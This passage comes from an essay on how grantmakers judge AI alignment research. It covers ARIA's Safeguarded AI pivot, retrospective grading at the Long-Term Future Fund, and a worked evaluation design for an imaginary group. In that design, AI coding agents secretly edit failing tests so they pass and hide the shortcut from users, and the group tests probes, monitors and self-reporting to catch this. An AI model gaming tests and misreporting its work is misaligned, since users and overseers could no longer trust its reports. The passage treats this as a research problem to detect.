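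The evidence is weaker for the rest of the cancelled work, which included modelling physical systems and training AI to control them safely. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann accepts that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She instead wants AI systems to learn a more compact kind of mathematical evidence that a simple program could check. ARIA may be right that better general models will make this easier, but the models' skill at proving code correct does not show that it will happen by default.

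### Where the money and the teams went

ARIA moved the £18 million to the first technical area, which it renamed "tooling". Researchers in that area would now build mathematical tools for checking software, computer chips and groups of AI agents, as well as the physical systems in the original plan. Their existing contracts, funding and objectives stayed the same.

The applications teams lost more, because ARIA dropped a planned second round in which a few of them would have built full products. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the early projects could run to their scheduled end, and the agency would consider extending a small number that had made exceptional progress. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains. That research is still useful, but ARIA no longer offers the grant it was meant to lead to.

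ARIA gave a different reason for this second decision. It said rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper protects people from an AI system only if the system's owner chooses to use one. If anyone can get a model that is good at hacking, power stations need software that such a model can't break into.

By May 2026 Ammann had become programme director and Dalrymple a technical adviser. In her thesis, Ammann gives a third reason for the change, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA had said in November that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, but the main route from the research to safer AI had changed, which makes this a pivot and not just an improvement. Dalrymple had always listed resilience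 as a benefit, so some of the old reasoning survives.

That month ARIA offered £20 million for work on cybersecurity. Under the new call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), three to six "blue teams" would build important software with machine-checked proofs of its security, and one independent "red team" would attack it. In the 2010s the American defence research agency DARPA built flight-control software with such proofs, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. But such proofs took a lot of work; proving 9,300 lines of one operating system correct took about 27 person-years. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann argues that AI is getting good at finding proofs, which is the slow part, and that the need is urgent because AI models are also finding flaws that experts had missed for decades. She presents the call as a way to find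 out how far AI can extend this approach, and warns that writing the right specification for a real system is still hard.

Kathleen Fisher, who led the DARPA programme, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when the November interview appeared. Dalrymple mentions her while explaining his leading idea for a demonstration, a firewall with a proof of correctness. The reasons for choosing cybersecurity are good, but an evaluator would still have asked whether anyone had seriously compared it with other options before Fisher arrived.

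ARIA treats applicants more considerately in the new call. Blue teams need to write only five pages, and ARIA warns on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that it may pause the call, close it early, or make no awards in a given round.

### A director who learns and decides

ARIA's programme directors write the thesis, follow the research closely, and direct the review, selection and funding of projects. An embedded evaluator also follows the research closely but does none of the other jobs. The evaluator in Cambodia could recommend taking work away from one organisation, but USAID took five months to act. Dalrymple needed only one conversation and one call once he knew that he could stop the selection.

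Deciding quickly matters when the decision rests on a trend that may look different in six months. The quick decision also kept ARIA from committing £18 million over two years to skills that AI companies might have developed anyway.

The drawback is that directors judge their own plans. Dalrymple did cancel a large part of a programme he had designed, which many founders would find hard. But nobody in his account had the job of arguing the other side, for example that general models might remain poor at modelling physical systems. The change of director did not bring in a fresh view either, because Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began and took part in the conversation that ended the award.

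An evaluator with no power over the money could still have helped by asking Dalrymple, before the decision, to write down which of the non-profit's planned skills he expected general models to acquire, and by when. ARIA could then have checked his forecasts during 2026, while it still had money to move again.

Expert reviewers from inside and outside ARIA assess the funding proposals, anyone with a conflict of interest must withdraw, and the director has to justify each recommendation internally. But these reviewers judge applications within a plan, and the interview mentions no outside review of the decision to change the plan.

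ARIA's formal duties to the public don't fill this gap. The 2022 Act that created the agency requires it to produce an annual report and accounts, which the National Audit Office audits. An audit can show whether ARIA spent the £18 million properly, but not whether moving it was wise. Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act when it set up the agency, so the public depends largely on what ARIA chooses to publish, though it has published more about this pivot than most funders would.

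The red team comes closer to an independent check. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds and proves its software for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA. The red team can watch the work throughout, much like an embedded evaluator. But ARIA wants a bidder that will try to break the software and report what happened, not one that sees the role as "primarily an embedded advisory function".

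This arrangement combines inside access with independence, and it can work because a successful break-in is hard to explain away. Few alignment claims have such a clear test. The red team's reports also go to ARIA, which gives blue teams a reason to prefer easy targets, although ARIA has to approve each target. The red team will test whether the software is secure, but its results won't show whether ARIA was right to fund cybersecurity.

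### Milestones that stop making sense

The 2025 call set two milestones that were sensible at the time but depended on the new non-profit, which was supposed to approve the requirements for the programme's software in May 2026 and take over maintaining the code in autumn 2027. Once ARIA had cancelled the award, the software teams could not meet either milestone, however good their work was. Ammann's thesis now lists the toolkit's maintenance after the programme ends as an open question.

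Outside progress can also make a milestone too easy. Suppose the non-profit had promised that its AI would prove 60% of a set of test problems by the end of 2026, at a time when public models could prove 30%. If a new public model then proved 70%, the non-profit could beat its target just by using that model, without contributing anything itself. ARIA partly anticipated this problem in its call by asking applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do and to predict how much general AI progress would improve the results over two years. A funder can also compare the grantee with the best public model on the day of the review.

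Dalrymple had avoided fixed milestones for the mathematicians in the first technical area. He expected them to change problems as often as every few months, and planned to judge them partly by how much other people built on their work. This approach makes sense for theory, but it relies on someone recording what became of each problem. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked some theory projects as active and others as closed, and "closed" covers both finished and abandoned projects.

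ARIA has otherwise kept decent records of the pivot. The original thesis is still online, and the funding page marks the machine learning area as cancelled and the applications area as "repurposed". But ARIA also renumbered the areas. "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning until 2025 and has meant applications since 2026, so a careless reader could credit the cancelled area with the applications area's results.

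A change of plan also tempts a funder to describe every abandoned goal as a lesson learned. A short table that starts from the original goals makes this harder:

| Goal in 2024 | What happened | Fair description |
|---|---|---|
| A platform for models, specifications and proofs | ARIA gave it more money and a wider scope | Still open |
| AI that builds such models and learns to meet the specifications | ARIA cancelled the main award before choosing anyone | Never properly tried |
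| A gatekeeper in everyday use in a critical physical system | ARIA dropped the round that would have paid for full products | Dropped, and not achieved |
| International agreement to rely on gatekeepers | ARIA came to think it unlikely in time | An assumption that looks wrong |

None of these is a success yet, and only the last is evidence against the original thinking. "Never properly tried" is especially worth recording, because another funder might otherwise assume that ARIA had tested the machine learning approach and it had failed.

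The revised thesis has a looser standard of success. The programme must produce "credible proof points" by its end, and ARIA promises to keep adjusting what counts as ambitious as AI improves. Adjusting the standard is reasonable when choosing the next eight-week target, but it would let ARIA call almost any result a success in late 2027. The pivot did not affect a firmer test in Dalrymple's thesis, which is whether experts who are not mathematicians can use the tools to describe their own systems. ARIA could run this test with a few grid engineers.

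## How grantmakers have judged alignment research after the fact

A funder can wait until a grant is over and grade what the research group produced, instead of putting an evaluator inside the group. This is the main alternative to developmental evaluation and the most obvious way to judge the work, but alignment funders have published very few of these evaluations.

One of the few public attempts to judge alignment research after the fact concerns the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small, speculative grants from pooled donations, increasingly for work on AI risk. The fund was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) explains how the fund's managers gave $875,150 to 21 grantees. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 had led them to reopen applications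 for two weeks, and they chose the grantees through independent voting and discussion.

### Twenty-three grants, two years later

Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, graded grants from that round and the previous one, in November 2018, after the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. For the other 23, he briefly searched Google and two forums where people in the field post their work, aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

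| Grade | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%. He found that intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate depends heavily on how one counts the six grants he couldn't grade, which had received more than a third of the money. Of all 23 grants, 48% did at least as well as expected. The figure is 65% without the ungraded six, and 74% if all six did at least as well as expected.

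At first he was inclined to count a lack of information against a grantee. But when he followed up on some of these grants, he learned that people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Anyone who had graded MIRI's private research by searching the web would also have had to put it in the "very little information" category.

Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants. One was $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views when he got the grant, and the nine he made afterwards averaged 107,000, so Sempere graded the grant "more successful than expected". He added that what mattered was whether the videos led to new researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't measure. The other grant was $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere graded it "as successful as expected", relying largely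 on the organiser's account because the centre's website was in Russian.

Sempere showed the other assessments to some of the fund's managers but didn't publish them. He thought that a bad public grade could hurt people who had taken a sensible risk, and that his grades were speculative and might be wrong. This was considerate, but it means outsiders can check hardly any of the results.

### When the grantee had changed plans

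A reader asked whose expectations the grades referred to. Sempere replied that he had judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose in the fund's published rationale or, if the plan had changed, something similarly valuable.

That rule is fair to a group that pivots. The imaginary debate group could earn a good grade for its sabotage monitor if the grader valued the monitor about as much as a working debate method. But the grade wouldn't depend on why the plan changed. A group that dropped debate after a careful experiment would get the same grade as one that dropped it out of boredom, if their monitors were equally good.

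Sempere had also seen only the fund's short descriptions and reasons, not the applications, so he often couldn't know the original plan in any detail. When another reader asked which kinds of grant had done well, he said that the less successful researchers seemed to have had vaguer plans. He then admitted that he might be rating their plans as vaguer because they had failed, a problem that a decision log would have reduced.

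The grades measure how surprising a grant's outcome was, not how valuable it was. One reader pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99% of the benefit, possibly even one of the disappointing ones. Another had the opposite reaction to Sempere's and took the number of successes as a sign that the fund was too cautious. That disagreement depends on how much the best grants achieved, which a count of successes doesn't show.

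### What the fund did next

The head of EA Funds welcomed the review and suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that forum readers rated highly enough, whatever its conclusion. Three years later, few evaluations had been published. In 2024 a critic searched the fund's public database and singled out a $100,000 grant for a video game about an AI safety problem. There was no sign of the game almost two years after the award. The manager who had assessed the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but said most early-stage projects of this kind fail. A colleague said the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation but been unhappy with the results, and that it should publish more.

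Grantees sent in progress reports every six months, and the managers used them when the same people applied again. Tom Barnes, a manager at a sister fund, says his fund had no process for evaluating past grants, but it asked grantees for a short form after six months and compared their original plans with their track record at renewal.

By the time the LTFF closed in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, so Sempere's 23 were less than 3% of the total. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he did not want to hand the name to a new team because he thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. He may well be right, but donors had no public record of graded grants to show how good that judgment had been.

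The successor's managers have promised more in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. They will publish quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact, starting before the end of 2026, and they ask donors to judge them by those reports. They expect most of their grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to do enough good to make up for the rest. They will be assessing their own decisions, though. Giving What We Can, a donor advice organisation, says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it has not yet evaluated the new fund.

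### Why Open Philanthropy stopped short of grading every grant

Open Philanthropy originally expected to publish an in-depth review of each grant. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explains why the organization changed its mind. It was making long-shot grants in the hope that a few would succeed on a large scale, and a funder learns very little when a grant with a 50% chance of working fails.

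This argument is persuasive for one grant but much less persuasive for forty. If a funder's staff give each of forty grants a 50% chance of success and only five succeed, they are bad at estimating chances and need to know it. Open Philanthropy partly checked for this by having its investigators, the staff who recommend grants, score their own earlier predictions when a grant came up for renewal.

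An example from Davis shows how easily a funder can judge a grant too soon. Open Philanthropy funded a programme to help Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The programme placed 58 farmers in 2016, against a goal of 150, and Open Philanthropy decided not to renew the grant. Two participating farms then secured 59 more visas without Open Philanthropy's help. Davis accepts that the funder may have given up too early, or that the first grant may already have provided the essential help. These explanations have opposite implications for whether to fund a similar programme.

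It can also be hard to tell whether a grant caused a success. Open Philanthropy spent $3 million on campaigns that got more than 200 American companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The first companies had made such promises before the funding arrived, and Davis notes that much or all of the campaigns' success may have been inevitable after that. Alignment funders have the same difficulty when a grantee's idea catches on while several other groups are close to it.

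### How funders decide on renewals

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still relies mainly on staff judgment. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator usually contacts the grantee about every six months to ask about progress and problems. Most grantees do not have to write formal reports. As the grant runs out, staff investigate again, much as they did the first time but with more attention to what has happened since, and senior staff approve or reject the recommendation. A first investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time, and a renewal can be quicker.

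With these check-ins, the foundation's programme officer would not have been surprised to find that the debate group had stopped working on debate. The officer would still have heard about the change only from the people who made it. The person recommending renewal may also have recommended the original grant, and if so has some reason to judge it favourably. Open Philanthropy included the question of how staff would evaluate a grant in its guidance to them, but did not require them to answer it separately.

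The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which shares managers with the LTFF, is one of the funders that publish their criteria. These include an applicant's theory of change, track record, ability to use more money and likely effect on the wider field. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* explains that one manager studies each application and scores it from -5 to +5. Other managers can add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. The criteria aren't scored separately, so a brilliant team with a vague plan can get the same score as an ordinary team with a clear one. At the LTFF, each manager also decided whether to estimate a grant's value numerically, as one of them explained in the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*.

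Other funders rely on outside experts. The research nonprofit FAR.AI says on its *Grantmaking* page that it has limited capacity to evaluate people, so it can consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. On Lightcone Commons, a platform that is distributing much of the LTFF's remaining money, evaluators rank projects and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow and how closely. Donors had distributed more than $100 million through this method before the platform adopted it. The method at least makes clear whose judgment a donor is trusting, but donors would choose evaluators better if they could see how the projects each one favoured had turned out.

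Much of the funding comes through calls for new proposals. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* describes a plan to give out about $40 million over five months in 2025 across 21 research areas, with applicants starting by submitting a 300-word note. The AI Safety Fund limited projects in one call to a year and $600,000. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* is open only to proposals that fit the foundation's listed research areas.

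Short grants and open calls make it easier to fund a pivot, since a group can present its new agenda as a new project instead of defending the old one. For the same reason, the group may never be asked what happened to the old one. A year is also a short time to test an agenda properly.

Renewals seem to be a neglected subject in philanthropy generally. *What we learned from our renewals process* reports that staff at the European AI & Society Fund looked for good practice before renewing 21 policy and advocacy grants, worth more than €2 million in total. They found plenty of advice about grantmaking but nothing specifically about renewals.

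### The dispute over informal methods

Jason Green-Lowe made the most sustained complaint about how grantmakers judge work in a seven-part series on the EA Forum, which he finished in June 2025. He had run the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress and had to stop work after five funders turned it down. He had an obvious grievance, but he also had letters that few outsiders see.

Green-Lowe published Open Philanthropy's rejection in full. The funder praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". It gave no score or benchmark and didn't explain what better aptitudes would look like. Longview Philanthropy said only that it had seen more promising opportunities. A reviewer for a third funder admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Green-Lowe also reviewed the careers of AI safety grantmakers at the five funders and found nobody who had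 made grants at a foundation outside the effective altruism movement.

He compared this with his earlier job, in which he helped about 30 counties award money for homelessness services. A programme could earn up to three points for getting its clients health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the results. He wanted alignment funders to write similar rubrics, and to overrule them when they had a good reason they were willing to put in writing.

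The letters show that these funders explain themselves badly to the people they reject. They are weaker evidence about how the funders reach decisions, because Coefficient Giving's investigators write up the case for a grant internally and applicants don't see it. The homelessness example also differs greatly from research, because an apartment is useful whether or not the theory behind the programme is correct, while a debate experiment is useful only if somebody learns from it. A rubric that gave points for delivering the proposed work would have lowered the debate group's score for stopping, even if stopping was right.

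Grantmakers' replies, some of them to earlier critics, were partly about the time and money evaluation takes. One LTFF manager said that tying payments to concrete criteria could easily double the time it took to assess an application. Another said the fund's average grant was about $40,000, compared with more than $5 million at GiveWell. GiveWell recommends global health charities and is known for its detailed analysis. Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested Sempere's review, thought a fund might reasonably spend 2% to 8% of its budget on evaluation. On a $40,000 grant that is $800 to $3,200, enough to pay a specialist to read the grantee's work but not to repeat an experiment.

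The cost argument is much weaker for a large funder. Green-Lowe estimated that about half a percent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance spending would pay for a couple of full-time staff to write and explain rubrics. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, replied that the shortage was of people. He said that very few competent candidates wanted to make grants full time, and that assessing the judgment of someone who would work only a quarter of the week took as long as assessing a full-time candidate's.

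The other reply was that specialists' judgment is better than any form. In his closing post, Parikh argues that full-time grantmakers rarely spend enough time on technical work to develop deep views of their own, and struggle to back promising but unfashionable ideas. The LTFF therefore relied on people who spent most of their week doing the sort of work they funded. Its successor has chosen a full-time team. The drawback of part-time specialists is that in such a small field they will often know the applicants. One reader of Parikh's post expected many of the final grants to go to friends and former colleagues of the grantmakers.

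Parikh's argument is a good reason not to decide grants by a points total. But the more a funder relies on judgment, the more it needs to know whose judgment is good, and it can find out only by checking how past decisions turned out. Recording a separate score for each criterion when the decision is made would take a specialist a few minutes and make the later check much more useful.

### Grading the debate group

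Suppose the foundation pays an outsider to grade its last 20 alignment grants, including the one to the debate group. Unlike an embedded evaluator, the outsider is independent of the group. They can also compare it with the other 19 and see, for instance, that most of them had published something other researchers used by the end of their second year. An evaluator embedded in one group for those two years could not say whether its progress was slow or normal. The programme officer also gets a plain grade, and nobody has to let a stranger into their meetings.

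The grader would find the monitoring software but probably miss the experiment that led to it, because the researchers never wrote it up. The grader might then reasonably conclude that the debate work had produced nothing. Interviews would help, as Sempere found when he contacted grantees, but by then the researchers would be explaining a two-year-old decision to someone whose grade could affect their next grant.

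The grade would also come too late to help the debate work. If the judges had misunderstood their instructions, someone who asked about it in the ninth month could have had the experiment rerun within weeks. A grader who finds the mistake after the grant has ended can only record that the group dropped debate on bad evidence.

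## A worked design for a group that may change agenda

A funder can have an evaluator working with the group in the ninth month and still get an independent grade at the end if it gives the two jobs to different people. The design below does this for an imaginary group, with invented staff, budget, experiments and results. Nobody has tried the whole design, so the example only shows how it is meant to work.

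The group has 12 people: a director, a research lead, eight researchers and engineers, and two operations staff. A foundation gives it $3 million a year for two years. A half-time evaluator costs $120,000 a year, or 4% of the budget. If each staff member also spends half an hour a week on the evaluation, the group loses just over 1% of its working time, worth about $37,500 a year.

The group's agenda is lie detection. AI coding agents sometimes take a shortcut, such as editing a failing test so that it passes, and hide this from the user. The group wants to catch this deception with a probe like the one Google DeepMind's team used to spot harmful requests. The researchers train the probe on simple factual lies, which are easy to label, and hope it will also detect hidden shortcuts. AI developers could then run it on agents at work and have people check the cases it flags.

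### The first month

USAID's *Advancing the Use of Developmental Evaluation* (2023) puts the early steps in a sensible order: confirm that the approach fits, choose the right evaluator, get staff used to the idea, and then place the evaluator fully inside the team.

The approach fits only if the group expects to make a real decision about its agenda within a year or so and someone has the power to make it. For *Developmental Evaluation: The Experience and Reflections of Early Adopters*, Cabaj (2011) interviewed 18 people who had used the approach, mostly in social programmes. One of them spent months with a large charity that wanted an evaluator for a project it was planning for homeless people. Whenever they found a suitable part of the project to work on, the charity said it wasn't very important, and the evaluation petered out.

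The researchers interview the candidates before anyone signs a contract. Another of Cabaj's interviewees lost months building trust after a funder signed the contract before introducing the evaluator to the grantee. Once hired, the evaluator works 30 hours a week for the first eight weeks and 18 hours a week for the rest of the year, which averages half time. In *Are you really ready for developmental evaluation?*, an article for the Center for Evaluation Innovation, Beer advises foundations to allow this extra time at the start because evaluators need several months to understand what a team is trying to do.

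In the first month the evaluator asks all 12 people separately how lie detection would make AI safer. Suppose the engineers expect to build a tool that developers run on every task, while the theorists mainly want to know whether different kinds of lie look alike inside a network. The difference matters because a tool has to raise very few false alarms, so the evaluator phones two safety engineers at AI companies. Both say they would switch off a monitor that flagged more than one honest report in a hundred, and this limit becomes one of the group's criteria.

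By the end of the month the group has a one-page theory of change, a rubric, a stopping rule, a decision log, and a written agreement on what the foundation will see.

The group should write down what it claims for its agenda before the results come in, because afterwards it will be easy to find a criterion that the results happen to meet. Beer would probably object to some of this design, since she writes that anyone who starts with pre-set questions and a fully developed theory of change has already missed the point. That is good advice about the evaluator's questions, which should change as the work does, but not about the group's claims.

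### The weekly routine

At Monday's planning meeting, the evaluator asks what the group learned last week that changed a plan, and which decisions are coming up. Over the next two days, the evaluator reads experiment plans and results and talks to three or four people for 20 minutes each. On Thursday, the evaluator sends everyone a page with one finding and one open question. In some weeks the evaluator will have nothing to report and should say so.

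Once a month the director, the research lead and the eight researchers each privately write down how likely they think the agenda is to meet its criteria. The evaluator shows the group the median and the range, without names. Once a quarter the evaluator writes a memo about whatever looks most worrying. One of Cabaj's interviewees sent a client a memo along the lines of "Houston, we have a problem!", and the client asked for four such memos a year.

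The evaluator has to press for evidence when the group makes a decision, which is difficult. Cabaj's interviewees described teams that were eager to learn but still made sweeping claims when making decisions. One interviewee recalled having to push a farming project more and more to connect its decisions to its data.

Finally, the evaluator keeps the log. Only two of the 18 interviewees named tracking changes as a core part of the job, though several did it in some form. Tracking matters more here because the foundation will later use the log to judge any pivot. The evaluator emails each entry to the chair of the group's board on the day it is written, so nobody can rewrite it unnoticed.

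### A rule for stopping

The group agrees on this rule in January:

> If the best probe catches fewer than 40% of hidden shortcuts on two of our three test models by 30 September, we will start no new lie-detection experiments and hold a review within two weeks. We will do the same if the probe does not beat a plain monitor on any model. At the review, we will stop unless somebody gives a written reason to continue. We can extend once, for two months.

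The plain monitor is a second language model that reads only the agent's written record of its work. The group includes it because Google DeepMind's team learned how easily a simple method can beat a sophisticated one.

Some evidence supports acting on bad results partway through a project. ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy research, lets its staff extend, shrink or end projects already under way. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that the staff made such changes often, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that the staff had cut were less likely to produce early results than other projects of the same final size. This may be because the staff correctly picked out the weak projects, or because the cuts themselves reduced their chances of early results.

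The main argument against such rules is that they are poorly suited to exploratory research. The National Academies' review *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* cites work by the economist Gustavo Manso suggesting that strict rules for ending projects are effective for incremental improvements, while exploration needs long time horizons and a tolerance for failure. The group's rule therefore applies only to the agenda, and the grant runs for its full two years even if the group drops lie detection. Some science funders already work this way. MIT News quotes a vice-president of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds biomedical research, saying that the institute gives creative scientists freedom even when that "means a change of research direction".

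### From first doubts to a decision

In March the median forecast is a 60% chance that lie detection will meet its criteria. By June it has fallen to 35%, and individual forecasts range from 10% to 75%. The research lead is surprised. The evaluator asks around and learns that a junior engineer suspects the probe reacts to any mention of failing tests, whether honest or not. She has told a colleague but not the lead, and she is happy for the evaluator to raise the concern.

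The group checks her suspicion in two days. It runs the probe on 50 honest reports that mention a failing test, and the probe flags 19 of them. The researchers spend the summer adding honest reports like these to the training data. The retrained probe raises fewer false alarms but misses more of the hidden shortcuts.

On 22 September they run the full test, with 300 hidden shortcuts for each model and both methods set to flag 1% of honest reports.

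| Hidden shortcuts caught | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 31% | 36% | 52% |
| Plain monitor | 44% | 47% | 49% |

The probe has fallen below 40% on two models, so the rule applies. Its lead on Model C is nine cases out of 300, which could easily be due to chance. An outside specialist spends two days looking for faults in the test and finds 14 wrongly labelled cases, but correcting them changes no figure by more than two points.

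The review takes place on 6 October. The evaluator has prepared a page on each option, including the evidence against it, and everyone writes down a preference before the discussion starts. One option arose by accident when the researchers were double-checking their labels for Model B. They asked the agent in a separate conversation whether it had taken a shortcut, and it admitted to 174 of the 300. Several people now want to train agents to admit taking shortcuts, and to find out when they don't.

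The director and the research lead make the decision on 9 October. The evaluator has no vote, but writes the log entry with them that afternoon.

| | Log entry, 9 October |
|---|---|
| Decision | Stop lie detection and start work on self-reporting. This is a pivot, because the new method depends on the agent's cooperation and the old one did not. |
| Evidence | The September test, the specialist's check, and Model B's 174 admissions |
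| Alternatives | Extend lie detection by two months; combine the probe with the plain monitor |
| Disagreement | Two people wanted the extension and three wanted the combination |
| Best argument against | An agent that is trying to deceive its users may not own up |
| Result expected | By 30 June, agents admit at least 85% of shortcuts on kinds of task they did not see in training. Median forecast: 45% |
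| Stopping rule | Review the agenda if the figure is below 65% on 30 June |
| Old agenda | Publish the test set and all results by 15 December |

An evaluator would probably have saved this group a few months at most. The September test would have exposed the weak probe anyway. But without the June check, the researchers would have had no time to try to fix it, and could have used that to argue for an extension.

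### How the foundation gets a verdict

Beer warns that a foundation's board will ask about impact, probably too early, and that its staff should plan for the question. In Cabaj's study, while the staff of a science museum were still changing some new exhibits, the managers wanted to know whether the exhibits worked. The evaluator gave them an answer but called it a "summative moment", because the exhibits had not settled enough for a proper summative evaluation and there was no money to gather more data. In the design proposed here, the board knows from the start that it will get a verdict in September of the second year, three months before the grant ends.

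The foundation hires two specialists who have never worked with the group and pays each $15,000 for about two weeks' work. Their combined fees are 0.5% of the two-year grant. They write separate reports that answer three questions: how the old agenda performed against the criteria set when it began, whether the pivot was reasonable given what the group knew at the time, and whether the new agenda deserves funding.

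| | Poor | Adequate | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agenda | The probe catches under 40% on two models, or beats the plain monitor on none | Anything between poor and good | It catches at least 60% on every model and always beats the plain monitor |
| Pivot | The group ignored its stopping rule, or wrote down its reasons only afterwards | It recorded its evidence at the time but neglected a serious alternative | It had an outsider check the evidence, compared the alternatives and recorded disagreement |
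| New agenda | The reviewer would reject it from any group | The reviewer would fund a short trial | The reviewer would fund it in full, even from a group they did not know |

The foundation sends the papers in two batches to limit hindsight bias. The reviewers first read the log up to 9 October and grade the pivot. They receive the results of the self-reporting work only after they have graded it. They also choose one experiment to rerun themselves.

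The programme officer's renewal memo might read like this:

> I recommend funding the group for one more year at $3 million, rather than the two years it asked for. The lie-detection results were poor by the group's own criteria. When the reviewers reran the test on Model A, the probe caught 30% and 33% of hidden shortcuts, close to the group's figure. Two outside teams now use the test set. One reviewer grades the pivot good and the other adequate. Both would have stopped the lie-detection work, but the second thinks the group was too quick to dismiss combining the probe with the monitor, and could have found the false alarms in March. Self-reporting is adequate so far. On new kinds of task, agents admit 71% of shortcuts, which is below the 85% target but above the 65% at which the group would stop. Neither reviewer knows whether an agent that meant to deceive us would admit its shortcuts.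 The group should test this by next June, using models it has trained to deceive.

A single overall grade would have hidden most of this. An officer might have liked the new agenda and forgotten the failed one, or minded the failure and penalized the group for stopping when it was right to stop.

### How a group could escape judgment

A group that changes its agenda needs new evaluation criteria, which gives it a way to avoid ever being judged a failure. Whenever results look bad, it can announce a new agenda and ask the funder to use criteria that fit it.

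This design closes most of that gap by freezing the old rubric on the day of the pivot. The reviewers still grade lie detection by the criteria from January of the first year, and the grade stays on the group's record through every later renewal. The new criteria cover only work done after 9 October, so the 174 admissions, which were a reason to start on self-reporting, can't count as its first success.

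Sometimes a group has a good reason to change its criteria without changing its agenda. A better public model might make an old target trivial, or researchers might realise they are measuring the wrong thing. The group can then log the new criteria and the reasons for the change before it sees the next result. The reviewers grade the work by both the old and new criteria and say which they find more informative.

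A group could still game this design. It could set easy targets at the start, so one reviewer spends half a day in the first month checking whether the targets are meaningful. It could also change agenda just before an important test, in which case the old agenda gets the grade "untested". That is fair once, since priorities do change. But after two untested agendas in a row, the foundation has received two years or more of plans and no results, and it should treat the second agenda as poor.

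### Why counting successes is weak evidence

The National Academies' review points out that outcome measures are inherently noisy for innovative work. A small calculation shows how noisy a foundation's count of successful agendas would be, even after a group has tried several.

Suppose good groups succeed with 30% of their agendas and poor groups with 10%, and that the result of one agenda doesn't affect the chances of the next. The foundation can't tell which kind of group it has funded and starts from even odds. The group then fails three times and succeeds once.

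| | If the group is good | If the group is poor | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| After three failures | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.1715 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.3645 | 0.1715 ÷ (0.1715 + 0.3645) = 32% |
| After one success | 0.1715 × 0.3 = 0.05145 | 0.3645 × 0.1 = 0.03645 | 0.05145 ÷ (0.05145 + 0.03645) = 59% |

If each agenda takes two years, the foundation has spent eight years and $24 million to move from 50% to 59%. The chance that the group's next agenda will succeed has also barely changed, from 20% at the start to 16% after the three failures and 22% after the success. A good group will fail three times in a row about a third of the time, and a poor group will succeed at least once in four attempts about as often.

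The assumption of independence is doubtful. A group keeps its leaders, software and habits when it changes agenda, and it may learn from its mistakes, as Redwood seems to have done. Its agendas may also share a flaw. If one mistaken belief was enough to make all three agendas fail, the foundation learns little more from the three failures than it would from one, and the chance that the group is good falls only to 44%.

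Grades for pivots can add information sooner, because the foundation gets one even when an agenda fails. Suppose reviewers would grade 80% of pivots by good groups as good, but only 50% of pivots by poor groups. After three failures and three well-graded pivots, the chance that the group is good would be about 66%, even without a success. But nobody has measured those percentages, and a group could be excellent at abandoning agendas and bad at choosing them. If a group's agendas keep failing, the foundation should eventually move its money, even if every pivot is graded well.

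### Who pays the evaluator

More than half of Cabaj's interviewees were unsure whom a developmental evaluator answers to. One simply answered to whoever signed the contract. Others found the question much harder when a funder was paying, and one needed a year to convince staff that they were independent of the funder.

According to Social Impact's *The Tradeoffs of External versus Internal Developmental Evaluation*, evaluators who report to the funder seem more independent and are more likely to share bad news and discuss changes of strategy. Those who report to the group get data more easily but tend to concentrate on small adjustments. The article gives no figures for these differences, and Social Impact sells evaluations. If the article is right, though, having the evaluator report to the group has a real drawback, because the most important decision here is a change of strategy.

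The evaluator still reports to the group's director, because staff won't tell a foundation's employee about half-formed doubts. Reporting to the director may make the evaluator reluctant to start a discussion of strategy, and the stopping rule reduces this problem by forcing a discussion on a fixed date. The foundation pays the $120,000 separately from the main grant, so the group can't save money by dropping the evaluation.

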